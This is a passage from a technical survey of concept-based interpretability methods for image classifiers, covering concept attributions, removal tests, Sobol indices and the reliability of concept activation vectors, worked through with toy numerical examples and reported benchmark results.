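| Multiplied by the concept map | 0.52 | 0 |

The concept's attribution is 0.52.

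Attributions don't add up across concepts, as De Santis and colleagues state, so 0.52 out of a total of 0.8 doesn't mean that the concept supplies 65% of the evidence for the class. Suppose a second concept has the same map as the first, and channel weights of 1 and 0.5. Its attribution is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and the two attributions sum to 1.07, which is more than the total. Both count channel 1 in full, because the formula doesn't divide a channel's credit among the concepts that use it. Adding up the scores therefore can't show whether a list of concepts is complete.

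The scaling also hides negative effects. Channel 3 lowered the logit by 2, but a concept carried by that channel would score 0, the same as a concept with no effect. Removing it also reduces the credit given to the other channels. Channel 1's 5 points at A became a score of 0.5, which corresponds to only 3.75 logit points because a score of 1 corresponds to 7.5. The largest rise sets the scale for each picture, so a score of 0.5 can mean 1 logit point in a picture where that rise is 2 and 10 points in one where it is 20. Scores are therefore on the same scale across classes within one picture, but not necessarily across pictures.

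### Presence inside an influence score

The concept map is one of the factors in a concept attribution, so the attribution doesn't measure influence alone. If the map's value at A were 0.5 instead of 1, the attribution would fall from 0.52 to 0.26 with no change in how the classifier uses its channels.

The mask is useful because a channel that responds to stripes may also respond to the slats of a fence. Without the mask, the concept would be credited for the fence as well. With it, the grass in the toy photo also correctly gets an attribution of 0, because its IG credit is 0 even though its presence is 1.

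A score of 0 can mean that the network didn't detect the concept, that it detected the concept but didn't use it, or that the concept counted against the class. The user can look at the map to rule out the first. An inaccurate map can also make the score too high or too low. If the map misses half of the striped flank, the score loses half of the credit there, and if the map extends onto the fence, the score includes the fence's credit.

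As with CAVLI, a concept's absence can never get any credit, because there is no region for the map to mark.

A test of contaminated example sets by De Santis and colleagues suggests how the factors interact. When they added 30 random pictures to 30 pictures of a concept, the concept's attribution rose slightly, although one would expect a vaguer concept to get less credit. They explain that the score then includes some credit from the background, and that the map's upper bound falls, so the map lights up more easily.

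### The ox and other natural images

When ResNet50V2 mistook an ox for a dalmatian, the method estimated that the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. This plausibly explains the mistake.

Attributions aren't shares of a total, so although spots account for more than half, a concept such as "black and white" or "short fur" might too. The estimate is good evidence that channels associated with spots carried much of the positive credit where the network detected spots. It doesn't show whether the network would have recognised the ox without them. The obvious way to find out is to remove the spots and run the network again.

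In a photo of a church interior, pews mattered more than arches for the "church" class. Arches were about equally important for "vault" and "altar", so they did little to help the network distinguish between those two classes. In an image of a bear, fur was highly important, while a saliency map had mainly highlighted the head and feet. In a network trained to classify celebrities by gender, lipstick and beards both contributed substantially, which De Santis and colleagues flag as a possible source of bias.

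To describe a whole class, the method averages a concept's attribution over 200 pictures. Stripes came out as important for zebras and spots for dalmatians. For a concept that appears only sometimes, the method uses only pictures that contain it, such as church interiors for pews and exteriors for steeples. The average therefore measures a concept's contribution when present. If pews had an attribution of 0.4 in interiors and half of all church photos were interiors, the average over all church photos would be about 0.2. An auditor who wants to know how much a shortcut matters in practice also needs to know how often the concept appears.

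The scores also depend on the layer. They usually grow towards the output, where channels are more specific to particular classes. But in some networks, "dimples" and "spherical" had a greater effect on "golf ball" in earlier layers. So the influence of dimples on "golf ball" has no single value, and a comparison between two concepts makes sense only if both are scored at the same layer or their order is the same across several layers.

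### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is another way to give channels credit, besides IG. It starts with the class's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second.

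Because LRP follows contributions instead of gradients at a single point, it can give credit to a saturated input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP scores depend on how a network is built, so two networks that give the same output for every input can get different LRP scores, whereas their IG scores must be the same. This objection matters less for an inner layer, where the aim is to describe one particular network, since two networks with identical outputs may well represent concepts differently. IG on inner activations is also specific to the network that produced them.

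Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, restricts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to selected channels. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero, and continues back to the pixels. This produces a heat map for one channel and one class, and the map's values sum to the channel's contribution. In one picture of a dog, a channel that responds to fur contributed more than one that responds to eyes, which an ordinary LRP map doesn't show.

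Unlike a CAV's concept map, this heat map depends on the class. If a channel is active but no later step leading to the class output uses it, its relevance is zero and its heat map is blank. These maps therefore show where a concept influences the output, and the network may have detected a concept even if its map is blank.

Achtibat and colleagues rank the channels by relevance, so the analyst also doesn't choose the concept in advance. They then work out what each channel responds to by looking at the pictures where it was most relevant to the class. For the northern flicker, dots on the bird's body were the most relevant feature. A channel for red spots marked the head, as expected, but also a red streak in the tail feathers that a person might not have thought to test.

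Here the scores do behave like shares, because each channel's relevance is counted once and the channels' scores add up to the layer's total. However, the scores are for channels rather than human concepts. Two separate channels responded to the flicker's dots, and a single channel can respond to several things, so an analyst who wants a figure for "dots" has to decide which channels to include.

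*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the same masking beyond images, to a network that takes genetic sequences as input. It uses the masking to find which bases contribute, through a given channel, to the output for a cell type.

### ConEx

ConEx, a system by Elisha and colleagues, combines relevance with concept maps and finds the concepts automatically. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation model outlines them in the pictures. ConEx keeps a concept if it appears in at least 15% of the class's pictures and passes a test of how well the outlines cover the object. On ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts. ConEx computes each CAV as a difference of means, using the outlined segments instead of whole pictures to include less of the background.

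For each concept and class, ConEx then multiplies the concept map by the weighted relevance at each position:

$$C(x,y) = \hat{M}(x,y) \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(p_k)\, R_k(x,y)$$

where $R_k$ is the LRP relevance of channel $k$ for the class. This is close to De Santis and colleagues' formula with LRP in place of IG, and presence is again a factor. ConEx normalises the concept map differently, and its formula doesn't set negative relevance to zero.

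ConEx adds a removal step to weight each concept. It blanks out the regions where the concept's map is above its mean and measures the relative drop in the class's probability. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the concept's weight is 0.25. The final saliency map is the weighted sum of all the concepts' maps. Like CAVLI's overlap score, however, this weight can't be used to distinguish dimples from roundness on a golf ball, which only the channel weights $p_k$ can do.

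Elisha and colleagues tested the final maps by insertion and deletion. Insertion reveals a picture's pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the class's probability rises. Deletion hides them in the same order and measures how quickly it falls. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.11 on insertion, where higher is better. The best of eight other saliency methods, IIA, scored 58.03, and IG on pixels scored 49.12. On deletion, where lower is better, ConEx scored 8.49, IIA 9.53 and IG 11.54. ConEx also came first on two other datasets and with two other convolutional networks.

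ConEx has only a narrow lead over IIA. In a comparison that replaced parts of ConEx, the full system with LRP scored 59.21 on insertion. IIA scored 58.39 alone and 58.96 inside ConEx. SHAP, which estimates each input's credit from many combinations of inputs, scored 47.54 alone and 56.99 inside ConEx. So once the concept maps and removal weights are in place, the choice of credit method makes little difference, at least on this measure.

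A version of ConEx that built its CAVs from whole pictures, as De Santis and colleagues do, scored 56.98. That favours segments over whole pictures, but it doesn't test the two attribution formulas against each other, because the rest of ConEx stayed the same. Elisha and colleagues didn't run insertion and deletion on Visual-TCAV itself because, they reasonably argue, a map for one concept shouldn't be expected to explain a whole prediction.

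Insertion and deletion can't establish that ConEx credits the right concept, because they test the order of the pixels in the combined map. If ConEx swapped the credit for dimples with the credit for roundness, the combined map and its score would stay the same. In a separate study, 58 people matched a highlighted ConEx concept to the right set of example pictures 72% of the time, compared with 58% for ACE, an earlier method that finds concepts by clustering. This is evidence that people can recognise the concepts, but not that the classifier uses them.

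The filter on concepts is a bigger worry for an auditor. A meadow behind a zebra or a surgical marker beside a mole isn't an attribute of the class and barely overlaps the object, so the filter would probably exclude it. If the classifier does rely on the meadow, an explanation that leaves it out is wrong about the classifier, though Elisha and colleagues count it as a strength that their maps exclude spurious correlations. With De Santis and colleagues' method, the auditor can at least supply pictures of meadows and test whether the classifier relies on them.

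### Why this class and not that one

These scores all explain one class at a time, but a classifier's mistakes usually involve two. For the ox photo, we want to know why the network scored "dalmatian" higher than "ox". A concept could contribute a lot to the dalmatian logit and just as much to the ox logit, and then it would explain none of the difference between them.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply integrated gradients (IG) to the difference between two logits, $z_a - z_b$, where $a$ is the target and $b$ is the foil. They keep the sign of each score, which is positive when the concept favours the target over the foil and negative when it favours the foil.

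Suppose a horse classifier has the logit $3h$ and is applied to the same toy photo, where $h = 0.5$. The horse logit is then 1.5, all of it from hooves. IG credits subtract as logits do, so the table needs no new calculation.

| Concept | Credit in the zebra logit | Credit in the horse logit | Credit in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hooves | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
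| Total | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Hooves are evidence for a zebra when only the zebra logit is considered (0.5), but evidence against a zebra when the alternative is a horse (−1). A method that scores a single class and drops negative values would report only the 0.5.

Visser and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation to find concepts instead of naming them in advance. It approximates each set of activations near the end of a ResNet50 as a mixture of patterns, with ten patterns per class and amounts that can't be negative. The amounts measure presence, and IG runs from a baseline where every amount is 0 to the amounts in the picture. A person then looks at example crops to decide what each pattern represents.

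One example compares a beagle with an English foxhound, which the network often confuses. Concept 9 was important for "beagle" in general but much less so for the choice between the two breeds. Concept 2 had a strongly negative score, so it favoured the foxhound, even though it came from the set of beagle patterns. Splitting the scores by logit showed that several of the important concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled out. Against a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with a beagle less often, more of the patterns clearly favoured the beagle. This plausibly explains why the network confuses the two breeds with a beagle at different rates, although the evidence comes from only two pairs.

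In a further test over 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary one-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil, where one would expect signs to matter most.

The scores' order and signs are more trustworthy than their sizes. The ten patterns reproduce the activations only approximately, and IG is computed on that reproduction. Completeness therefore guarantees that the scores add up to the change in the reproduced margin, which may differ from the change in the real margin. Visser and colleagues advise caution about using the scores' full magnitudes. The patterns also come only from the target class, so they may not include a feature that only foxhounds have.

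## Removing a concept and measuring what changes

A contribution score can't show whether the network would still have mistaken the ox for a dalmatian without its spots. Many researchers therefore define a concept's influence as the change in the output when someone changes only that concept. Changing nothing else is difficult, whether the analyst edits the picture, switches off channels or removes a concept direction from the activations.

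### Editing the picture

Comparing photos that have a concept with photos that lack it isn't enough to measure the concept's influence. Suppose the toy zebra classifier is given savanna photos with grass and fully visible hooves, and zoo photos with neither. Stripes are at 1 in all of them, so the zebra logit is 4 for the savanna photos and 3 for the zoo photos. The extra point comes from the hooves, though the comparison alone could suggest that it comes from the grass. Painting out the grass in a savanna photo would leave the logit at 4.

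Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a definition:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output, and $do(C=1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the picture rather than selecting pictures that already have it. Real photos rarely come in pairs that differ only in the concept, so they trained a generative model to produce both versions. They tested the method on pictures whose contents they could control, such as coloured digits.

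Image generators have improved greatly since then. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to change one element of a photo's caption, such as the weather or the background. A text-guided editor then alters the photo to match, and *LANCE* compares the classifier's outputs on the two versions.

A big advantage of editing the picture is that the analyst doesn't need to know how the network encodes the concept. But the result depends on the quality of the edit. If the edit removes a zebra's stripes and also smooths its coat, the measured effect reflects both changes.

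### Switching off channels

The simplest intervention inside the network is to set a channel's activations to zero. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes. They removed the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer one at a time and, for each scene class, ranked the channels by how much accuracy the class lost.

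For "ski resort", the four most important channels responded to snow, mountain tops, houses and treetops. Switching off all four cut the network's accuracy at deciding whether a scene was a ski resort from about 81% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Switching off the top 20 channels left the network little better than guessing, but it still reached about 78% when only those 20 were kept.

If switching off a small group of channels that respond to snow makes a classifier worse at recognizing a class, that is strong evidence that the class depends on those channels. It is weaker evidence that the class depends on snow, because switching off a channel also removes anything else it responds to, and other channels may still carry information about snow.

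### Deleting a concept direction

A concept activation vector (CAV) lets an analyst remove a concept that is spread over many channels. De Santis and colleagues used this to check their concept attributions. They start with the position-averaged CAV, whose entry for channel $k$ is $p_k$, and measure how far the activations at each position point in its direction:

$$\alpha(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k p_k f_k(x,y)}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

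Even random pictures have some activation in this direction, so they compute the average of $\alpha$ over all positions in the random pictures and call it $\beta$. Only the excess over $\beta$ counts as the concept:

$$D_k(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\alpha(x,y) - \beta\right) p_k$$

The method subtracts $D$ in steps of a tenth. After each step, it sets any negative activations to zero, runs the rest of the network and records the class's logit.

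For the CAV $(2, -1)$ from the striped-texture example, the zebra's flank had activations of $(4, 0)$. The weighted sum is 8 and the squared entries add up to 5, so $\alpha = 1.6$. If $\beta = 0.2$, the excess is 1.4 and $D = (2.8, -1.4)$. Halfway through the deletion the flank's activations are $(2.6, 0.7)$, and at the end they are $(1.2, 1.4)$. The meadow, at $(0, 3)$, has an $\alpha$ of −0.6 and does not change. The second channel went up on the flank because subtracting a direction with negative entries adds activation as well as removing it. The result may be unlike anything the network produces from a real picture.

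The summary figure is the area under the logit curve. If the logit falls steadily from 8 to 4, the area is 6. The logit falls faster when the concept is more influential, which makes the area smaller. De Santis and colleagues also report an insertion curve, which tracks the logit as the concept is put back. Its area is measured above the logit's lowest value and is 2 in this example. The insertion curve is the same curve in reverse, so it doesn't provide independent evidence.

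The test covered 49 concept-class pairs, with 200 images per pair, always at the last layer. Concepts were ranked by attribution within each class, and the deletion areas were then averaged for each rank.

| Network | Highest attribution | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 14.23 | 18.37 | 18.87 |
| InceptionV3 | 11.00 | 12.10 | 12.96 |
| VGG16 | 9.68 | 10.32 | 10.75 |
| ResNet50V2 (celebrity faces) | 5.87 | 8.70 | – |

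The areas rise with rank in every network, as expected if attributions track influence. The size of the effect is easier to see from the logit after full removal, which is the deletion area minus the insertion area. For ResNet50V2 on ImageNet, this logit is 10.0 for the top-ranked concept, 17.9 for the second and 18.9 for the third. Removing the third concept barely changes the logit, so the average logit must start near 19, and removing the top concept lowers it by roughly 9. The order also held within individual classes, with a rank correlation of 1.00 in every network except InceptionV3, where it was 0.75.

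The attribution and the deletion use the same CAV, so an error in the CAV affects both. If the "striped" CAV picks out savanna grass, the attribution measures the grass's contribution, the deletion removes the grass, and the two agree. The test can show that a direction matters to the network, but not that it represents the concept it is named after. The test isn't completely circular, because the attribution weights channels only by the CAV's positive entries, while the deletion also changes the channels with negative ones, so the two could have disagreed.

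### Why the last layer is an easy place to agree

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) also uses deletion curves to test rankings of concepts. Like Visser and colleagues, Fel and colleagues describe a layer's activations as a mixture of patterns. A pattern such as the grass behind a St Bernard may be needed to reconstruct the activations but not to recognise the dog, so they measure importance separately, by changing the amounts of the patterns and recording the output.

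In their deletion test, they set the concept amounts to zero one at a time, starting with the concept that a method ranks as most important. If the ranking is good, the score drops sharply early on. Their insertion test starts with every amount at zero and adds concepts back, so the insertion curve isn't just the deletion curve in reverse, as it is in De Santis and colleagues' version.

Fel and colleagues proved that at the layer just before the logits, four ranking methods all get the best possible deletion and insertion results: integrated gradients (IG), the gradient multiplied by the concept's amount, removing one concept at a time, and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks. This is because the logit is a weighted sum of the concept amounts at that layer, so each concept makes a fixed contribution regardless of the others, and all four methods rank the concepts by that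 contribution.

De Santis and colleagues' result is less impressive than it looks, because ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 compute the logits from their last feature maps by averaging and applying one linear layer, so integrated gradients and concept removal should largely agree there. An earlier layer would have been a harder test. When Fel and colleagues compared eight importance methods across the blocks of a ResNet50, the scores were generally less faithful in blocks further from the output.

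### Turning concepts down at random

Removing concepts one at a time misses how they interact, so *CRAFT* (2023) uses total Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis that includes interactions. Like Visser and colleagues, it finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, but it uses random crops of the pictures. The pictures are those the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, because leaving out the mistakes could hide a bias. When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises them again at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts.

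To score the concepts, the method multiplies each concept's amount by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It repeats this many times. As Fel and colleagues write it, the index for concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid m_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

where $z$ is the class score and $m_{\sim i}$ stands for every multiplier except concept $i$'s. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers are held fixed. A concept that the network ignores gets 0.

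If the logit is $3a + b$ and both concepts are fully present, removing $a$ lowers the logit by 3 and removing $b$ lowers it by 1. The Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance depends on the square of the effect. So $b$ has an index of 0.1 even though it supplies a quarter of the logit. Squaring also removes the sign, so the indices would be the same for $3a - b$, where $b$ lowers the logit.

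*CRAFT* uses the Sobol index instead of TCAV's gradient, on the grounds that gradients in large networks are noisy and get noisier further from the output. That is a fair reason, but the Sobol index requires many forward passes per picture.

A single score for a whole class can also hide pictures in which the network relies on a different concept. Fel and colleagues used IG to find the most important concept in each lemon picture. It was peel texture in about 90% of them. When it was "a pile of round, yellow objects", the network was right only 40% of the time.

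### When the reconstruction changes the answer

All of these scores depend on rebuilding the activations from a short list of concepts, and the rebuilt activations may not give the original prediction. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with the rebuilt ones. With CRAFT's concepts, accuracy on trains fell to 40% even with no concepts removed.

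Their remedy is to choose the concepts so that the predictions survive. With $A$ for the activations, $U$ for the amounts, $W$ for the patterns and $h$ for the rest of the network, FACE minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^{\top}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(UW^{\top})\right)$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities from the original and rebuilt activations, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ. Top-class accuracy on the rebuilt activations stayed at 100% for every class shown.

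FACE also did best at deletion. Bhusal and colleagues measure the area over the accuracy curve, so here higher is better. On ImageNet with the ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE, an earlier factorisation method, 0.484. With MobileNetV2, the scores were 0.882, 0.646 and 0.346. For four types of celebrity photo, such as blond hair or wearing a hat, FACE led CRAFT by only 0.635 to 0.604 on the ResNet-34.

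It is less clear what FACE's large lead over CRAFT in deletion means. On ImageNet with the ResNet-34, the KL divergence was only slightly better, at 0.220 for FACE and 0.240 for CRAFT. FACE's importance scores are also more concentrated in a few concepts. A method could get an excellent deletion score by packing everything that identifies a rabbit into one "concept", since removing it would destroy the prediction at once, but that concept would explain very little. For rabbits, FACE ranks fur on the body first, while CRAFT ranks the head first. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that FACE is closer to the model's reasoning, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people can interpret FACE's concepts.

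### When either concept is enough

Removal has a serious weakness when two concepts can stand in for each other. Suppose a dalmatian logit depends on spots, $a$, and floppy ears, $b$:

$$z = 4\cdot\min(1,\,a+b)$$

In a photo with $a = b = 1$, the logit is 4. Removing either the spots or the ears leaves it at 4, because the other is enough on its own. Measured by single removals, neither concept has any influence, yet removing both lowers the logit to 0.

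IG does better here, giving each concept 2 points, for a total of 4. On the path from zero, $a$ and $b$ rise together, and the logit rises until each reaches 0.5. The gradient for each concept is therefore 4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which averages 2. The total Sobol index is 0.6 for each concept, because the random multipliers sometimes lower both at once.

Only some of the tests above can detect this. Bau and Zhu rank channels by removing one at a time, so two interchangeable channels would end up at the bottom. De Santis and colleagues' deletion and insertion tests would both show a flat line for either concept, because the other concept stays in place throughout. Fel and colleagues' insertion test starts with no concepts present, so the logit jumps to 4 with whichever concept they add first.

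Still, IG and Sobol indices can't show that the concepts are interchangeable. For comparison, a classifier that needs both concepts could have the logit $4\cdot\min(a, b)$. In the table, the network predicts dalmatian if the logit is above 3.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lost by removing one | 0 | 4 |
| Logit lost by removing both | 4 | 4 |
| IG credit for each | 2 | 2 |
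| Total Sobol index for each | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Smallest sets that keep the prediction | {spots}, {ears} | {spots, ears} |
| Smallest sets whose removal changes it | {spots, ears} | {spots}, {ears} |

The two classifiers work in opposite ways, but IG and the Sobol index give them identical scores. The difference matters to an auditor because, if one of the concepts is a shortcut, removing it from the training pictures does not fix the problem when the network has another, equivalent shortcut.

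### Listing sets of concepts

The last two rows of the table are the kind of explanation computed in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026). An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both must be minimal, meaning that no concept in the set is superfluous.

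They take each concept's direction from CLIP, a model that matches text with pictures, and learn a linear map between CLIP's activations and the classifier's. One of their three ways of erasing a concept sets its strength to zero and keeps the strength of every other concept the same. This matters when concepts overlap. For example, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and activations of $(2, 1)$, both concepts have a strength of 2. Subtracting the activations' component along the first direction leaves $(0, 1)$, which cuts the second concept's strength to 0.8. Their method gives $(0, 2.5)$, which keeps the second concept's strength at 2 but, as a side effect, raises the second activation from 1 to 2.5.

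The main obstacle is the number of possible concept sets, since a vocabulary of 300 concepts has $2^{300}$ subsets, or about $10^{90}$. Even checking that one set is sufficient means trying every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. Under that assumption, a single forward pass with every concept outside the set erased is enough to check sufficiency.

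They report evidence for the assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against the class. Suppose stripes add 3 points to zebra's lead over horse, a mane adds 0.5 and hooves subtract 1. If everything except the mane is erased, zebra leads by 0.5, so the quick check accepts {mane} as sufficient. Restoring the hooves then puts horse ahead by 0.5.

The search still takes a lot of computation with the shortcut. Trying every set of one or two concepts out of 300 takes up to 45,150 checks per picture, and sets of three would add almost 4.5 million. Canizales and colleagues therefore stopped their exhaustive search at two concepts. They also ran a more sophisticated algorithm, which uses each kind of set to look for the other, for at most 250 rounds, and they stopped any run after ten hours. With one of the erasure methods, they found no sufficient sets within these limits for any of the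 four behaviours they focus on.

Where the search worked, it produced too many sets for anyone to read. For cars that a ResNet18 classified correctly, one algorithm found about 43 sufficient sets per picture. Also testing sets found in other car pictures raised this to 548. For lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture, the figure was over 10,000. Spots-or-ears redundancy may therefore be normal in real networks, though some of these sets probably come from overlapping entries in the vocabulary.

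For each of the four behaviours, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer sets to explain every picture in the sample. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more pictures than larger sets did. A set can also include a concept whose strength in the picture is negative. One contrastive set for ships consisted of "bay" and a negative "countryside". This approach can therefore include a concept's absence in an explanation, which a heat map of regions can't.

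The concept names call for more caution than the sets. One of the most widely shared explanations for ship pictures combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and "fairy" alone was among the top explanations for satellite photos of crops. The classifier may rely on something odd, or CLIP's direction for "fairy" may match some pattern in the fields, and erasing the direction changes the prediction in either case.

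*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) gives an exact guarantee without assuming that every concept helps. The method works at the layer just before the logits and requires each activation to stay between 0 and 1. Because the logits are weighted sums, the worst case can be calculated directly. In the zebra example, with all three activations at 1, fixing only the stripes leaves a lead of at least 3 − 1 = 2, so {stripes} is sufficient. If only the mane is fixed, the lead could fall to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so {mane} is not sufficient.

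The quickest search sorts the activations once and drops them one by one, which takes little computation even with thousands of activations. The result is minimal but depends on the order of removal, and finding the smallest possible set becomes impractical for large layers. Most modern networks use ReLU, which has no upper limit, so an analyst would have to change the network or accept a statistical guarantee. The "concepts" are also single activations, which may not correspond to anything a person could name.

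## Whether a concept map shows the right thing in the right place

Concept maps, contribution scores and removal tests that use a concept activation vector (CAV) are only as reliable as the CAV itself. Its direction can be wrong in several ways, and even a good CAV can produce a map that marks the wrong place.

### Directions that cancel noise

A linear classifier learns whatever direction best separates two sets of pictures, which may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a layer has two channels. One responds to the concept plus an unrelated property, such as brightness, and the other responds only to brightness:

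$$a_1 = c + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

Here $c$ is 1 in pictures with the concept and 0 in the others. The noise $n$ varies from picture to picture and averages 0 in both sets.

The noise makes $a_1$ alone an unreliable measure of the concept, but $a_1 - a_2$ equals $c$ exactly. A classifier therefore learns the direction $(1, -1)$, which uses the second channel to cancel the noise. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, because the noise averages out and the concept raises only $a_1$.

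Suppose the logit for some class is $a_2$, so the concept has no effect on it. The table gives the logit's sensitivity along each direction and the concept score each direction assigns to two pictures.

| | Classifier, $(1, -1)$ | Difference of means, $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the logit $a_2$ | −1 | 0 |
| Score with the concept, $n = -1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Score without the concept, $n = 2$ | 0 | 2 |

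The classifier's direction wrongly suggests that the concept counts against the class. (Scaling the CAV to length 1 changes the −1 to about −0.71.) But the classifier's direction is better at detecting the concept, since the difference of means gives a higher score to the picture without it. Doumanoglou and colleagues use one direction for how a network encodes a concept and another for reading it out. De Santis and colleagues use the difference of means for both, so their influence scores avoid the classifier's sign error, but their maps may be noisier than necessary.

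Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the difference of means a pattern-based CAV. They derive it by asking how much each channel changes with the concept label $t$:

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\mathbf{a}, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

With a yes-or-no label, this is the difference of means up to a constant factor.

To compare the methods, they inserted concepts into pictures. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma photos in a skin-lesion collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group, and generated cartoon birds in which a single part, such as the beak, defined each class. Since they had each picture with and without the concept, they could measure how the concept changed the activations. In every convolutional layer of a VGG16, on all three datasets, the pattern-based CAV was closer to the direction of that change than a support vector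 machine's weights. The support vector machine separated the pictures better, as in the two-channel example.

Classifier weights also depend on each channel's scale. If the activations of the channel that carries the concept are 1,000 times larger, a classifier can use them with about a thousandth of the weight, so the CAV points less along that channel. Rescaling the channels before training helps, but the pattern-based CAVs still aligned better in Pahde and colleagues' tests.

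The difference of means, however, requires the noise to have the same average in both sets. If the concept pictures are brighter, so that $n$ averages 0.5 in them, the difference of means becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the logit $a_2$ looks sensitive to the concept. The classifier would still find $(1, -1)$. Choosing comparison pictures that match the concept pictures in everything except the concept would fix this, but that is difficult with photos from an image search.

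### How much the comparison pictures matter

A CAV depends on both the concept pictures and the comparison pictures, but analysts usually choose the comparison pictures with much less care. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, designed an attack that manipulates a CAV to push its sensitivity scores towards chosen signs, and demonstrated it on a small image classifier. The attack is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much ordinary choices of comparison pictures change the results.

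Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network to recognise melanoma and then trained CAVs for 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks. With random skin photos for comparison, the CAV classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when experts had marked the comparison photos as lacking the feature. It was 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which are possible shortcuts.

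An auditor could easily misread maps from these CAVs. If the map for "ruler" is crisp and the one for "irregular streaks" is vague, part of the difference may come from the example pictures rather than only from how well the network represents each concept. A simple check before looking at any map is to measure each CAV's accuracy on pictures held back from training.

A concept activation vector (CAV) also varies with the random pictures used to compute it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, with the concept pictures fixed, a CAV's variance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. They confirmed this on image, text, tabular and multimodal data, using between 10 and 300 random examples.

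Adding random pictures doesn't reduce the variation from the choice of concept pictures. Schnoor and colleagues' formula for the variance of the difference of means divides each set's variance by its number of pictures, then adds the results. If both sets have a variance of 1, 30 concept pictures and 30 random ones give a total of 1/30 + 1/30, or about 0.067. Using 3,000 random pictures with the same 30 concept pictures only reduces this to about 0.034.

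A TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures whose logit rises along the CAV, and using more random pictures often doesn't stabilise it. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra photos have sensitivities very close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the signs of those sensitivities, so the score can move between 0.7 and 0.9 however precise the CAV is. For a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs with a modest number of random pictures each. For a stable CAV, which a map needs, they recommend the difference of means with as many random pictures as is practical.

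A stable CAV can still be wrong. With more pictures, the classifier in the two-channel example would only settle more firmly on $(1, -1)$.

### Different layers give different answers

An analyst also has to choose a layer. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs from two layers consistent if adding one in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other in the later layer, for every picture:

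$$f(\mathbf{a} + v_1) = f(\mathbf{a}) + v_2$$

where $f$ is the part of the network between the layers. A single ReLU is usually enough to break this. Suppose $v_1$ raises an activation by 2. After the ReLU, the increase is 2 if the activation started at 3, 1 if it started at −1, and 0 if it started at −3. No single $v_2$ matches all of these. Nicolson and colleagues proved that exact consistency requires $f$ to be linear apart from a part that repeats at intervals of exactly $v_1$, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

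They measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50. Ordinary CAVs from neighbouring layers matched better than random directions, but even a vector optimised to match left some error. They suggest that CAVs in different layers represent different components of the same concept.

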